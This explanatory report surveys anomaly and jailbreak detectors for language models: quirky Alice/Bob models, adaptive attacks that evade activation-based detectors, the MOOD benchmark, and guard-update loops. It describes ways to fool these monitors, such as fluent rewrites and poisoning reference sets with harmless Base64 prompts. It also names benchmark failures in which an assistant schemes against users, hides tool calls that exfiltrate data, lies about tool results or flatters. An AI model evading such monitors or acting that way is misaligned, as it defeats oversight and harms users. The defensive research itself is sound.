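A harder test keeps the prompts almost the same and changes how the model produces its answer. Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposed this problem, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022. He was concerned with models that respond to cues their supervisors don't know about. Such a model might give answers that look right but are produced for the wrong reasons, and nobody could label examples of this in advance. As Johnston and colleagues describe the idea, a detector would only need to identify when the internal process behind an answer differed from the process behind trusted answers, without explaining the model's reasoning.

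Researchers at EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group where Johnston and colleagues did their work, tested this with "quirky" models. They trained a model to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. For example, a prompt might ask whether Alice thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. Replacing Alice with Bob changes one word of the prompt, but it also changes how the model should arrive at its answer.

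In the first version, published in December 2023, detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95. But every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could tell them apart by the name alone. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for normal prompts and 16 for anomalous ones. They fitted the detectors to prompts with four of the normal names, then tested them on a mix of prompts with the other 12 normal names and prompts with 12 of the anomalous names. Performance with the Mahalanobis score fell on many of the datasets, in some cases by a lot, and clearly improved only on modular addition.

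The test questions were also harder than the trusted ones. The detectors were fitted only on questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested only on questions from the hardest quarter. A useful detector therefore has to accept new names and harder questions while still flagging the faulty rule.

### What the detectors measured

Besides the Mahalanobis scores, Johnston and colleagues tried the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an activation with the density around its neighbours. An activation in a sparse area scores highly only if its neighbours lie in denser areas, so the method can handle clusters of different widths.

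They applied both kinds of score to activations and to estimates of what influenced the answer. The estimates come from attribution patching. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, it approximates how the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the head's output a were replaced by its average ā:

effect ≈ (ā − a) · g,

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the preference changes with a. A model that follows a different rule might rely on different heads even if its activations look ordinary.

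Two other methods guessed directly what the anomaly was. One used a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. The other measured how much the model's answer changed when it was asked the same question again after "no" was suggested as a possible answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over datasets, with a dash where the paper reports no result.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
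|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow, fitted density | – | 0.581 |
| Misconception probe | 0.642 | – |
| Suggested answer | 0.506 | – |
| Activations, with unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

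The last row is the excess-variance method, which had the advantage of seeing many examples of a single quirk.

Changing the scoring rule made little difference to which tasks were easy. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis score and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 when both used activations. The Mahalanobis score's correlation was 0.99 with the count of new sparse-autoencoder features but only 0.60 with an attribution method, so attribution offered some independent information. However, simply combining attribution with activations did not improve the results.

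The detectors worked even when the faulty rule gave the right answer. Alice's and Bob's rules often give the same answer, and on those questions the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.828 on Mistral, compared with 0.790 where the answers differed. We would expect this result from a detector that responds to an unusual process, but also from one that responds to some internal marker of the Bob-like names. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the names trigger the faulty rule.

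### Near-perfect on addition, near chance on sentiment

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the mean AUROC over all detectors and, after the slash, the highest AUROC of any detector.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 / 1.000 | 0.932 / 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 / 1.000 | 0.921 / 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 / 0.976 | 0.971 / 1.000 |
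| City populations | 0.909 / 0.987 | 0.494 / 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 / 0.952 | 0.524 / 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 / 0.957 | 0.529 / 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 / 0.760 | 0.528 / 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 / 0.642 | 0.415 / 0.572 |

The best results are too optimistic for an operator, who would need anomalous examples to know which method and layer to pick.

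Some of the failures come from the model and the data rather than the detectors. Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, science questions or sentence implication, so there was little to detect. In the science dataset, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A detector fitted to the easy questions would therefore score even the normal test answers as unusual.

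These problems don't explain the results for sentiment or for Llama on populations. Llama learned the faulty rule in both cases, and detection worked well for Mistral on the population questions despite a similar shift in their answers. EleutherAI also found that, outside arithmetic, the rule changed Llama's answers less strongly than Mistral's, which could make it harder to detect. But the strength of the effect doesn't reliably predict how well detection works, since detection was poor on sentiment even where the effect was strong, and good on modular addition in Mistral, where it was weak.

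The best predictor was how far apart the two behaviours lay in activation space. The researchers measured this as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / total variance,

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the difference between the averages accounts for a quarter of S as a share of the total variance. At an S of 0.01, that is only 0.25%, and everything else that varies between prompts makes up the rest.

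In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's layer 16 activations for city populations, the direction of greatest variation separated normal from anomalous prompts, while the next direction largely separated easy questions from hard ones. The detector could therefore tell the faulty rule from a harder question. For sentiment, activations at the same layer separated true answers from false ones but not Alice-like prompts from Bob-like ones.

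S can be used to explain the failures only afterwards, because calculating it requires labelled examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's outputs as a substitute that needs no labels, but it was only weakly related to S. Llama was the more capable of the two models and the harder to monitor, but two models are too few to show whether this is a trend. The group concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority.

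## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Except for three backdoors that Min and colleagues trained to keep the LCF score low, the attacks described so far were designed to make the model comply, not to evade a detector. Once a company puts a detector into a product, people will look for prompts that pass it, and recall measured on older attacks may be a poor guide to how often those prompts succeed.

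### What the attacker can see

An unaware attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. They use published jailbreaks or invent new ones, and judge them only by whether the model complies.

An attacker with query access can send prompts to the product and learn a little from each reply about what the detector accepts. LCF returns a fixed message when it flags a prompt, so the attacker can tell that the detector stopped it, rather than the model's own refusal training. The attacker would learn much more from a product that displayed the anomaly score, because they could see whether each change to a prompt brought the score closer to the threshold. But this attacker has to send many prompts, which the operator may notice.

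An attacker with full access has the model's weights and the whole detector, including its layer, reference statistics and threshold. They can score prompts on their own computer without the operator seeing. Both Zhang et al. and Derya and Sunar test this kind of attacker, who can change the prompt but not the model or the reference set.

Tests that give the attacker full access are relevant even to a chatbot whose weights are secret. Most of the published detectors use public reference sets, such as Alpaca, so an outsider could build a close copy of the detector for any open model. Attacks also carry over between models. Derya and Sunar note that GCG suffixes found on open models worked on models whose weights the attackers could not see.

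Testing against an attacker with full access is also useful as a worst case, since a detector that keeps its recall there should keep it against anyone who knows less. If the detector fails this test, the result is harder to interpret, because an attacker with less information might still be caught.

### What a fixed score leaves open

An attacker who knows the detector only has to keep the quantities in its score within their normal range. LatentBiopsy, Llorente-Saguer's angle score, reduces the 896 numbers of a Qwen2.5-0.5B activation to a single angle. Any prompt whose angle is close to the harmless average passes, whatever the rest of the activation encodes.

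A Mahalanobis score adds up the squared deviations in every direction, so a threshold on it limits their total but not how they are distributed. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and a threshold of 4,307 on D², ordinary variation in the other directions accounted for most of that total. But if an activation matched the harmless average exactly in all the other directions, it could lie √4,307, or about 65.6, standard deviations out along the harmful direction and still pass.

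A detector that reads only one layer has another weakness, because it doesn't constrain the activations at other layers. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can leave the harmful signal in those layers.

This doesn't prove that such prompts exist. An attacker can only choose words, and changing one word changes thousands of activation coordinates at once, so the attacker can't set them individually. The prompt must also still convey the request, or the model can't carry it out. Some trace of the request must therefore remain in the activations, though not necessarily where the detector measures. Only a test against a determined attacker can show how far the detector can be evaded in practice.

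### Rules for a fair test

The tester should set the threshold before the attack begins, using harmless prompts that the test doesn't reuse. Otherwise a detector can look robust by flagging nearly everything. The tester should also report the false positive rate measured during the test, since it may differ from the target.

An attack should count as successful only if the same prompt both evades the detector and obtains harmful output. If an attacker tries 100 harmful requests, and 60 draw a harmful answer and 40 evade the detector, the number that do both could be anything from 0 to 40. Multiplying the two rates gives 24, but that is right only if the two outcomes are independent, and they may well not be. The overlap would be smaller if changes that make a prompt look harmless also stop it from working, and larger if the requests that easily draw a harmful answer also tend to evade the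 detector.

An attack's success rate should be calculated over every request the attacker tried. Before proposing their own detector, Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield, an earlier activation-based detector, on Llama 3 8B. They report a success rate of 53.4% in the strongest setting, but this counts only the 88 requests for which their search produced a candidate prompt. The attack succeeded on about 47 of the 100 requests they started with.

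Testers should judge a detector by its result against the best attack, because an attacker can choose which attack to use. Averages over many versions of an attack include versions that nobody would use. For the same reason, the test should include ordinary jailbreaks as well as those adapted to the detector.

Finally, people other than the developers should run the test. JBShield's developers tried informed attacks themselves and reported a success rate of 0%. A low success rate can result from a weak attack as well as a strong detector, and developers have little reason to keep improving an attack on their own work.

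### Five detectors at full access

Zhang and colleagues tested five detectors that use a model's internal signals, including their own MTK. For each detector, they set the threshold on 200 harmless prompts, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. They then tested it on 500 other harmless prompts and 500 attack prompts, which they made by adapting GCG to that detector.

Besides MTK, which ranks reference prompts at every layer, they tested:

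- HSF, which classifies the activations of the last few tokens
- HiddenDetect, which measures how closely the last token's activation aligns with a direction linked to refusals
- SaP, which encloses the safe activations at one layer in a region with flat faces and flags anything outside it
- GradSafe, which compares the gradient that a prompt produces in the model with the gradients from known harmful prompts

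The first column of figures below gives recall on ordinary GCG prompts for Llama 2. The other columns give recall on the adapted prompts and the joint success rate, which Zhang and colleagues calculated by multiplying the attack's success rate by the share of attacks the detector missed.

| Detector | Ordinary GCG, recall | Adapted, Llama 2: recall | Joint success | Adapted, Vicuna: recall | Joint success |
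|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

The first four detectors offered almost no protection, even though their thresholds were loose enough to give false positive rates between 3% and 9% in the test. Loosening the thresholds further would not have solved the problem. HSF already flagged a larger share of harmless prompts with alarming words than of the adapted attacks on Llama 2. Lowering its threshold would have caught more attacks, but it would also have caused even more false alarms on prompts like these.

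MTK did far better, although the share of attacks it missed on Llama 2 rose from 5% to 24%. The share of adapted prompts that both worked on the model and evaded MTK is uncertain because it was calculated by multiplying the two separate rates. On Llama 2, 72% worked on the model and 24% evaded MTK, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. On Vicuna, it could be anywhere from 3% to 15%.

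Zhang and colleagues also ran 27 versions of the attack on MTK with Llama 2. Recall averaged 85%, and the calculated joint success rate never exceeded 19%. But in seven versions, the attack worked on the model at most 5% of the time, and MTK caught every prompt. Without those seven, recall averaged 80%. In another version, 38% of the prompts worked on the model and recall fell to 52%. Multiplying that 38% by the 48% that evaded MTK gives a joint success rate of 18%, but the true rate could be as high as 38% if every prompt that worked also evaded MTK. Counting the prompts that did both would have given the true rate.

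Zhang and colleagues suggest that MTK resists these attacks because it captures regularities that are hard to imitate. A simpler possible explanation is that ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't follow small improvements in the score directly and has to optimize an approximation instead. The three approximations in the test gave very different results, and a better one might make the attack more effective. The other four scores change smoothly, which makes them easier to attack.

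All the adapted prompts came from GCG, but an informed attacker might do better by starting from SAA, another automated attack. On Vicuna, MTK detects ordinary GCG prompts with an AUROC of 0.957, but its AUROC for SAA prompts is only 0.835.

Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method, MTK, so their comparison between it and the other detectors deserves more doubt than their finding that the other detectors failed. They had good reason to make their attacks on those detectors strong, and the attacks worked. It is difficult for an outsider to judge whether they tried as hard to defeat MTK.

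Zhang and colleagues list all four detectors that failed as needing jailbreak examples, so none of them is a safe-only density detector. MTK isn't safe-only either. The experiment therefore gives no recall figure for a Gaussian, mixture or nearest-neighbour score fitted only to harmless activations. There is little reason to expect these scores to resist attack better, because each is also a fixed function of the activations, and the Mahalanobis distance changes smoothly. Derya and Sunar cite earlier research in which attackers bypassed Mahalanobis detectors on raw activations, though those attackers could alter the model's input vectors directly instead of only its text.

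### RTV, a Mahalanobis detector built to resist attack

After defeating JBShield, Derya and Sunar examined the prompts that had passed it. On Llama 3 8B, plainly harmful prompts lay on one side of zero along the refusal direction and harmless prompts mostly on the other. The successful attack prompts lay in between at layer 18 and moved towards the harmful side by layer 32. The two researchers built a detector to look for this pattern and called it Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It works as follows:

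1. At layers 18, 25 and 32, subtract one average activation from the other, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The difference is that layer's refusal direction.
2. For each prompt, measure how closely the activations of the last five tokens align with the refusal direction at each of the three layers. This gives 15 numbers.
3. Fit one Gaussian to these numbers for the harmless prompts and another for the harmful ones, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
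4. Score a new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of the two centres, and flag it if the distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores in the calibration set.

RTV treats both harmless and plainly harmful requests as normal, and flags prompts that resemble neither. It lets the plainly harmful requests through and relies on the model to refuse them. RTV therefore needs no examples of jailbreaks, but it does need examples of plainly harmful requests as well as safe ones.

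At a false positive rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 of the prompts that had been so effective against JBShield, and at 1% it caught 133 of them, or 81%. These prompts are an easy test because they inspired RTV's design. Derya and Sunar also tried nine standard jailbreaks, with 50 prompts each. RTV caught every prompt from five of them, including translations into Zulu and requests written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. It caught 88% of ordinary GCG prompts, 72% of prompts from AutoDAN, which searches for readable jailbreaks, and 58% of prompts from PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites a request in natural prose.

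They then gave an attacker full access to RTV, with a limit of 600 search steps per request. An attack counted as successful only if the prompt evaded RTV and an automated judge rated the model's answer unsafe. Two versions of the attack succeeded on 4% and 7% of requests. The more successful version took 514.5 steps on average, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. If the 7% figure is based on 100 requests, the true success rate could plausibly lie between 3% and 14%.

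Derya and Sunar attribute the low figure to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. They argue that stopping the model from refusing pushes activations one way along the refusal direction, while imitating a harmless prompt pushes them the other way. This is doubtful because the model normally answers harmless prompts, so it should be less inclined to refuse a prompt that matches them along that direction. The results also suggest that the two aims are compatible, since every prompt that evaded RTV also got the model to comply.

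The attack may have been weak. The text describes it as moving prompts towards the harmless group, but the printed formula favours prompts further from that group. If the code follows the formula, part of the attack worked against the attacker. In a pilot run, the attack did best when this part had the smallest weight tried, as we would expect from such a mistake. The formula may instead have been misprinted, which could be checked against the code.

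The 13-fold increase in attack effort is also hard to interpret. The successful attacks took 181 steps on average, while most of the others reached the step limit. Derya and Sunar infer that, for most requests, no prompt both gets the model to comply and evades the detector. An independent run with a higher limit would test this.

### Attacks that need no knowledge of the detector

An attacker who knows the detector can still use an attack that ignores it, so they can do at least as well as the best ordinary attack. PAIR prompts evaded RTV 42% of the time, far more often than the prompts designed to evade it did. Derya and Sunar don't say how many of those PAIR prompts drew harmful answers, so the 42% can't replace the 7% as a joint success rate. But the 42% does make 7% a poor estimate of the risk from someone who has full access and can choose any attack.

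They attribute the misses to the fluency of PAIR's prompts, whose activations are close to those of harmless prompts, and consider this a difficulty for any detector of this kind.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* acknowledges that attackers could study its method to get around it, but its experiments use existing attacks. The closest to an adaptive test uses attacks spread over several turns, which were written to get past a model's refusals and not to evade the detectors. KCD and MCD still missed these attacks until they were given examples. Before that, detection accuracy on them was 11.2%, close to or below the detectors' false positive rates on harmless inputs.

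### Why robust detection is no shortcut

Research on adversarial images offers a theoretical reason to expect these difficulties. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting and rejecting images an attacker has slightly altered is not much easier than labeling them correctly. Researchers had struggled for years to build classifiers that label such images correctly, and detection had looked like an easier goal.

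Consider a system that either labels a picture or rejects it. For a given picture x, the system is robust up to a distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr showed how to turn this system into a classifier that never has to reject an altered picture and is robust up to ε/2. When the new classifier receives a picture x′ that an attacker has moved at most ε/2 from x, it does the following:

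1. If the original system accepts x′, use its label.
2. If not, search all the pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts, and use that label.

The search always finds a picture, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the system accepts x. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the label must be correct. If the original system is robust for 90% of pictures, the new classifier is robust for at least 90% too.

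The theorem can be used to check claims about detectors, though it doesn't provide a usable classifier because the search would take far too long to run. If a claimed result implies a classifier much more robust than any yet built, the detector was probably tested against a weak attack. Tramèr found that this was the case for most of the published image detectors he examined.

The argument also applies to jailbreaks if we treat the language model as a classifier that either answers a request or refuses it. An attack succeeds if the model answers a disguised harmful request and the detector lets it pass. The argument is simpler here than for images, because refusing is the right response to a disguised harmful request, whereas rejecting an altered picture of a cat doesn't identify the cat. The operator can therefore count every flag as a refusal, so the model and detector together form a classifier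 that is robust to the same disguises, without the search or the halved distance in the image version.

A detector that withstood every disguise would robustly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which is what refusal training and guard models already try to do. Fitting the detector only to harmless prompts reduces the labeling needed, but it doesn't make this separation any easier.

The theorem's use of distance carries over badly from images to text. The proof works for any distance, including the number of words changed. But image researchers can assume that a tiny change to the pixels leaves a cat looking like a cat, while changing one word can make a harmless prompt harmful. "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread" differ by one word, so a system that refuses the first and answers the second can't be robust to every one-word change.

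We would have to count only rewrites that preserve the request, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between two such rewrites. Many jailbreaks would be far from the original request on any simple measure, because they add long stories, translate the request or spread it over several messages.

Tramèr's check can't be applied to MTK or RTV in the same way without a shared measure of distance. For images, one can look up the best robustness anyone has achieved at half the distance and compare. No such record exists for rewritten requests, so the theorem can't be used to predict how far either detector's recall should fall. The theorem also concerns an attacker who finds a successful alteration whenever one exists, but someone who can only send queries to a chatbot may never find it.

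## Running the detector alongside other safeguards

A product can run an anomaly detector and a guard model together. The detector is worth running if it catches some attacks that the guard misses without adding too many false alarms, even if it misses most attacks overall. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution, to measure how much an anomaly score improves a guard.

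### Seven failures missing from the training data

The guard's training data consists of prompts from HH-RLHF and replies that a language model wrote with a chosen level of harmful intent. A second model judged how harmful each reply was, and its scores determined whether each of the 85,164 conversations was labeled safe or unsafe. Developers who use the benchmark may build monitors only from a pretrained model, this data, and about 534,000 general examples of instruction-following.

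The test sets contain seven kinds of failure that the safety data leaves out:

- **Jailbreaks** (583 conversations), such as a harmful question written in a simple cipher
- **Missing tools** (1,458), where the assistant pretends to have a tool it lacks, or says that a failed tool call succeeded
- **Hidden tool calls** (1,488), such as emailing a user's data to someone while checking whether 17 is prime
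- **Insecure code** (1,998), where the assistant writes code with a security hole
- **Scheming** (1,006), where the assistant writes out a plan to harm the user without being noticed, then replies
- **Extreme sycophancy** (2,203), where it flatters the user instead of answering truthfully
- **Controlling replies** (1,499), which steer the user towards actions that will hurt them

A pretrained model has probably read about jailbreaks and insecure code, so these failures are missing only from its safety training data. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn what counts as unsafe mainly during safety training. This is plausible, but a truly new attack would be missing from the pretraining data too, and might be harder to detect.

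### Adding an anomaly score to the guard's score

The combined score is a weighted sum,

S = S_guard + λ S_anomaly,

where λ sets how much the anomaly score counts. Suppose the guard gives a harmless conversation −3, a familiar kind of harmful one 4 and a jailbreak −2, and their Mahalanobis distances are 60, 60 and 95. A guard with a threshold of 0 misses the jailbreak. With λ at 0.1, the three totals are 3, 10 and 7.5, so a threshold of 5 catches both harmful conversations.

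A larger λ can make the combined score worse at catching familiar harm. With λ at 1, the totals are 57, 64 and 93. Another harmless conversation, with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 70, would total 67, so a threshold high enough to let it through would also let through the familiar harmful conversation. Feng and colleagues therefore chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate. They did not use any of the seven unseen failures to choose it.

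They also tried perplexity as the anomaly score. They trained a language model to predict the text of safe conversations, then measured how badly it predicted new ones. If the model gives the n tokens of a conversation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the usual formula for perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

Perplexity needs no harmful examples, but it measures the text rather than the activations of the model being protected. A few very improbable tokens may raise it only slightly. A 200-token conversation in which every token had a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If 100 of those tokens had a probability of 1/20 instead, the perplexity would be 8.9. If only five had a probability of 1/1,000 instead, it would be 4.6. Feng and colleagues normalised the perplexity and activation-based anomaly scores and averaged them.

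### Large gains on jailbreaks, almost none on insecure code

The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Kind of harm | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With perplexity | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
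| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| *Average of all eight* | 38.8% | 44.8% | 43.1% | 45.7% |
| *Average of the seven unseen kinds* | 31.3% | 38.1% | 36.3% | 39.2% |

The paper's headline averages cover all eight rows, including familiar harm. The last row gives an average, calculated for this report, that excludes familiar harm. The gain is slightly larger on this average, but even the best combination misses about 60% of unseen failures.

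Both anomaly scores helped most with jailbreaks. Perplexity did better than the Mahalanobis score on extreme sycophancy, but it lowered recall on both kinds of tool deception, where averaging over all tokens hides the few surprising ones.

Feng and colleagues report that, with their largest Qwen guard, the Mahalanobis score helped most with failures, such as tool deception and insecure code, whose activations lay far from the line between familiar safe and unsafe conversations. But they measured relative gains, and the guard's rise from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code is infinite in relative terms. In percentage points, the guard gained more on sycophancy (6.5), which lay close to the line.

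The method has a serious weakness in detecting insecure code. The Gemma monitor with the Mahalanobis score flagged 1.8% of conversations containing insecure code, but nearly all harmless conversations in Swahili. A conversation in which a user asks for code and gets working code is ordinary, and a security hole changes little of it.

Much of the benefit depended on labelled data. When Feng and colleagues measured the distance in the last-token activations of the pretrained model instead of those of the guard, average recall rose only from 38.8% to 39.4%. Training the guard on labelled data had evidently made its activations more useful for anomaly detection. Choosing λ also required labelled harmful conversations, so no detector in the table used only safe data. Feng and colleagues give no results for either anomaly score on its own.

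The gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. The Mahalanobis score raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% at a 2% false positive rate, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at a 0.5% rate. These figures are less certain because the same comparison gives 43.1% at a 1% rate, while the main results give 44.8%.

### Replacing a guard 20 times larger

Feng and colleagues report that adding anomaly scores to a small guard improved recall more than using a guard with 20 times as many parameters. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard with both anomaly scores averaged 36.7% recall, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard alone averaged 36.0%.

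The small monitor's lead comes from scheming, where it caught 43.3% and the large guard caught 24.8%. The small guard caught 35.8% of scheming even without anomaly scores, so the scores don't explain much of that advantage. The large guard did better on familiar harm and on controlling replies.

The result did not hold for Gemma 2. The 2-billion-parameter guard with both scores averaged 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the 27-billion-parameter guard alone. Adding both scores to the larger guard raised its average by only 0.4 percentage points. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained this guard with unsuitable settings.

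Combining five trained copies of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard by taking their highest score lowered average recall to 37.1%. The five guards made nearly the same mistakes. An extra monitor helps when its errors differ from the guard's, even if it is weaker than the guard.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found the same with supervised monitors at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Averaging the scores of a probe and a separate classifier worked better than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers, even though one of those two was larger and took more compute to run than the probe. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifiers' scores than the classifiers' scores were with each other.

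### What to do with a flagged prompt

The simplest response to a flagged prompt is to block it, but then every false alarm means refusing a harmless request. Anthropic's combined system would have refused about one in 2,000 requests on real traffic, counting both harmful and harmless ones. No detector fitted only to safe prompts has shown useful recall at a threshold that strict.

Sending flagged prompts to a slower check allows a much looser threshold, because a false alarm then costs some computing time instead of a refusal. In Anthropic's system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

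0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

An anomaly detector with a 5% false positive rate would send about as much traffic to the second stage. But the second stage only checks prompts that the first stage flags, so if an anomaly detector with 46% recall were the only first stage, the whole system could catch at most 46% of attacks.

The anomaly detector would do better as an addition to a probe. Suppose the probe escalates 900 of 1,000 attacks and the anomaly detector escalates half of the other 100. The second stage receives 950 attacks, but it still has to recognise the extra 50 as harmful, and a classifier trained on the same kinds of harm as the probe may well let them through. A person or a general-purpose language model with written instructions would be a better second check for these prompts.

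*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade that passes prompts with low probe scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Blocking the highest-scoring prompts makes sense for a probe trained to recognise harm. But an anomaly detector often gives its highest scores to harmless prompts in an unfamiliar language or format, so its highest-scoring prompts should also go to the language model.

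Reviewers can also improve the system by adding harmless flagged prompts to the reference set and using harmful ones to train the guard.

### AdaptiveGuard, a guard that learns from flags

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, automated part of this loop. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that had built a customer-service assistant on a language model. Their guard is a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with about 137 million parameters. It works as follows:

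1. Train the guard on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all under 100 characters long.
2. During training, also show it 17,176 jailbreaks, so that it learns to treat unusual prompts differently from ordinary ones.
3. Average the activations of each prompt's tokens at the second-to-last layer, and fit two Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix, one to the safe prompts and one to the unsafe ones.
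4. Flag a new prompt if its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer centre exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances.
5. Update the guard on each flagged prompt with a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

The detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks made by ten methods, with a precision of 96.8%. These figures imply about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary test prompts, a rate of 3.5%. A 99th-percentile threshold should give 1%, and the rate was probably higher because Yang and colleagues set the threshold on the same prompts they used to fit the Gaussians. Length may have made the jailbreaks easy to detect, since several of the methods wrap a request in a long template and the training prompts were all short.

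The guard needed a median of two updates on the flagged jailbreaks to reach its best recall on a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard, and its performance on ordinary prompts hardly changed. When Yang and colleagues updated one guard on all ten attacks in turn, it caught every held-out example of each. They tested it on each attack when it learned that attack, so the result doesn't show whether it still caught the earlier attacks at the end.

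These updates used only real jailbreaks, which makes the loop look safer than it would be in use. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 prompts are jailbreaks. At the measured rates, the detector would flag 955 of them and about 35,000 other prompts. If the system then trained the guard to treat every flagged prompt as unsafe, 97% of the training examples would not be jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues did not measure how the updates changed the guard's handling of unusual but harmless prompts, so a guard that had learned to block anything unusual would still have done very well in their tests.

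### How an attacker could poison the updates

An attacker can exploit such a loop by choosing the prompts the guard learns from. If the system automatically labels flagged prompts unsafe, an attacker could send thousands of harmless questions in an unusual dialect or about a rare illness. The guard would learn to block similar questions, including those from people who need answers.

Human review prevents this, but an attacker can instead send harmless requests in the format of a planned attack, such as soup recipes encoded in Base64. The detector flags them as unusual, a reviewer correctly judges them harmless, and the operator adds them to the reference set. Base64 now looks normal to the detector, so an encoded request for malware may pass. The attack may need few prompts, since twenty examples were enough to make most Swahili conversations look normal to the Mahalanobis detector.

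Yang and colleagues did not test either attack. An operator could limit how many examples come from one account and wait to add a new kind of prompt until many unrelated users have sent it. The operator could also keep a fixed set of known attacks, measure recall on it after each update, and undo any update that lowered recall. To guard against the Base64 attack, that set would have to include harmful requests in Base64. Before adding any new harmless format, the operator should write some known harmful requests in that format and check that the system still catches them.

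### Testing traffic in batches

Some attacks are easier to detect in a batch of prompts than in any single prompt. An attacker searching for a working jailbreak may send hundreds of slightly different versions, each looking fairly ordinary. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) uses a two-sample test to check whether a batch of activations comes from the same distribution as activations from harmless traffic. The test needs harmless traffic for reference but no examples of attacks.

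A standard statistic for such tests is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a function k(x, y) that is close to 1 when two vectors are similar and close to 0 when they are far apart. For a reference batch X and a new batch Y,

MMD² = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between harmless prompts, 0.8 between attacks, and 0.2 between a harmless prompt and an attack. A batch containing only attacks then has an MMD² of 0.6 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 1, while a batch containing only harmless prompts has an MMD² of about 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.

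*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) shows how to set a threshold for this statistic without attack data. The detector is meant to catch people who query a model to copy it, and it compares text embeddings instead of the protected model's activations. The method draws many pairs of harmless batches and calculates the MMD² of each to measure how large the statistic gets by chance. The operator can then set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless pairs exceed it.

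The main difficulty is dilution, because MMD² shrinks in proportion to ε² when attacks make up a share ε of the batch. In the example, it falls from 1 to 0.01 when 10% of the prompts are attacks and to 0.0001 when 1% are. Random variation in MMD² is inversely proportional to the batch size, so detecting a share ten times smaller takes a batch 100 times larger.

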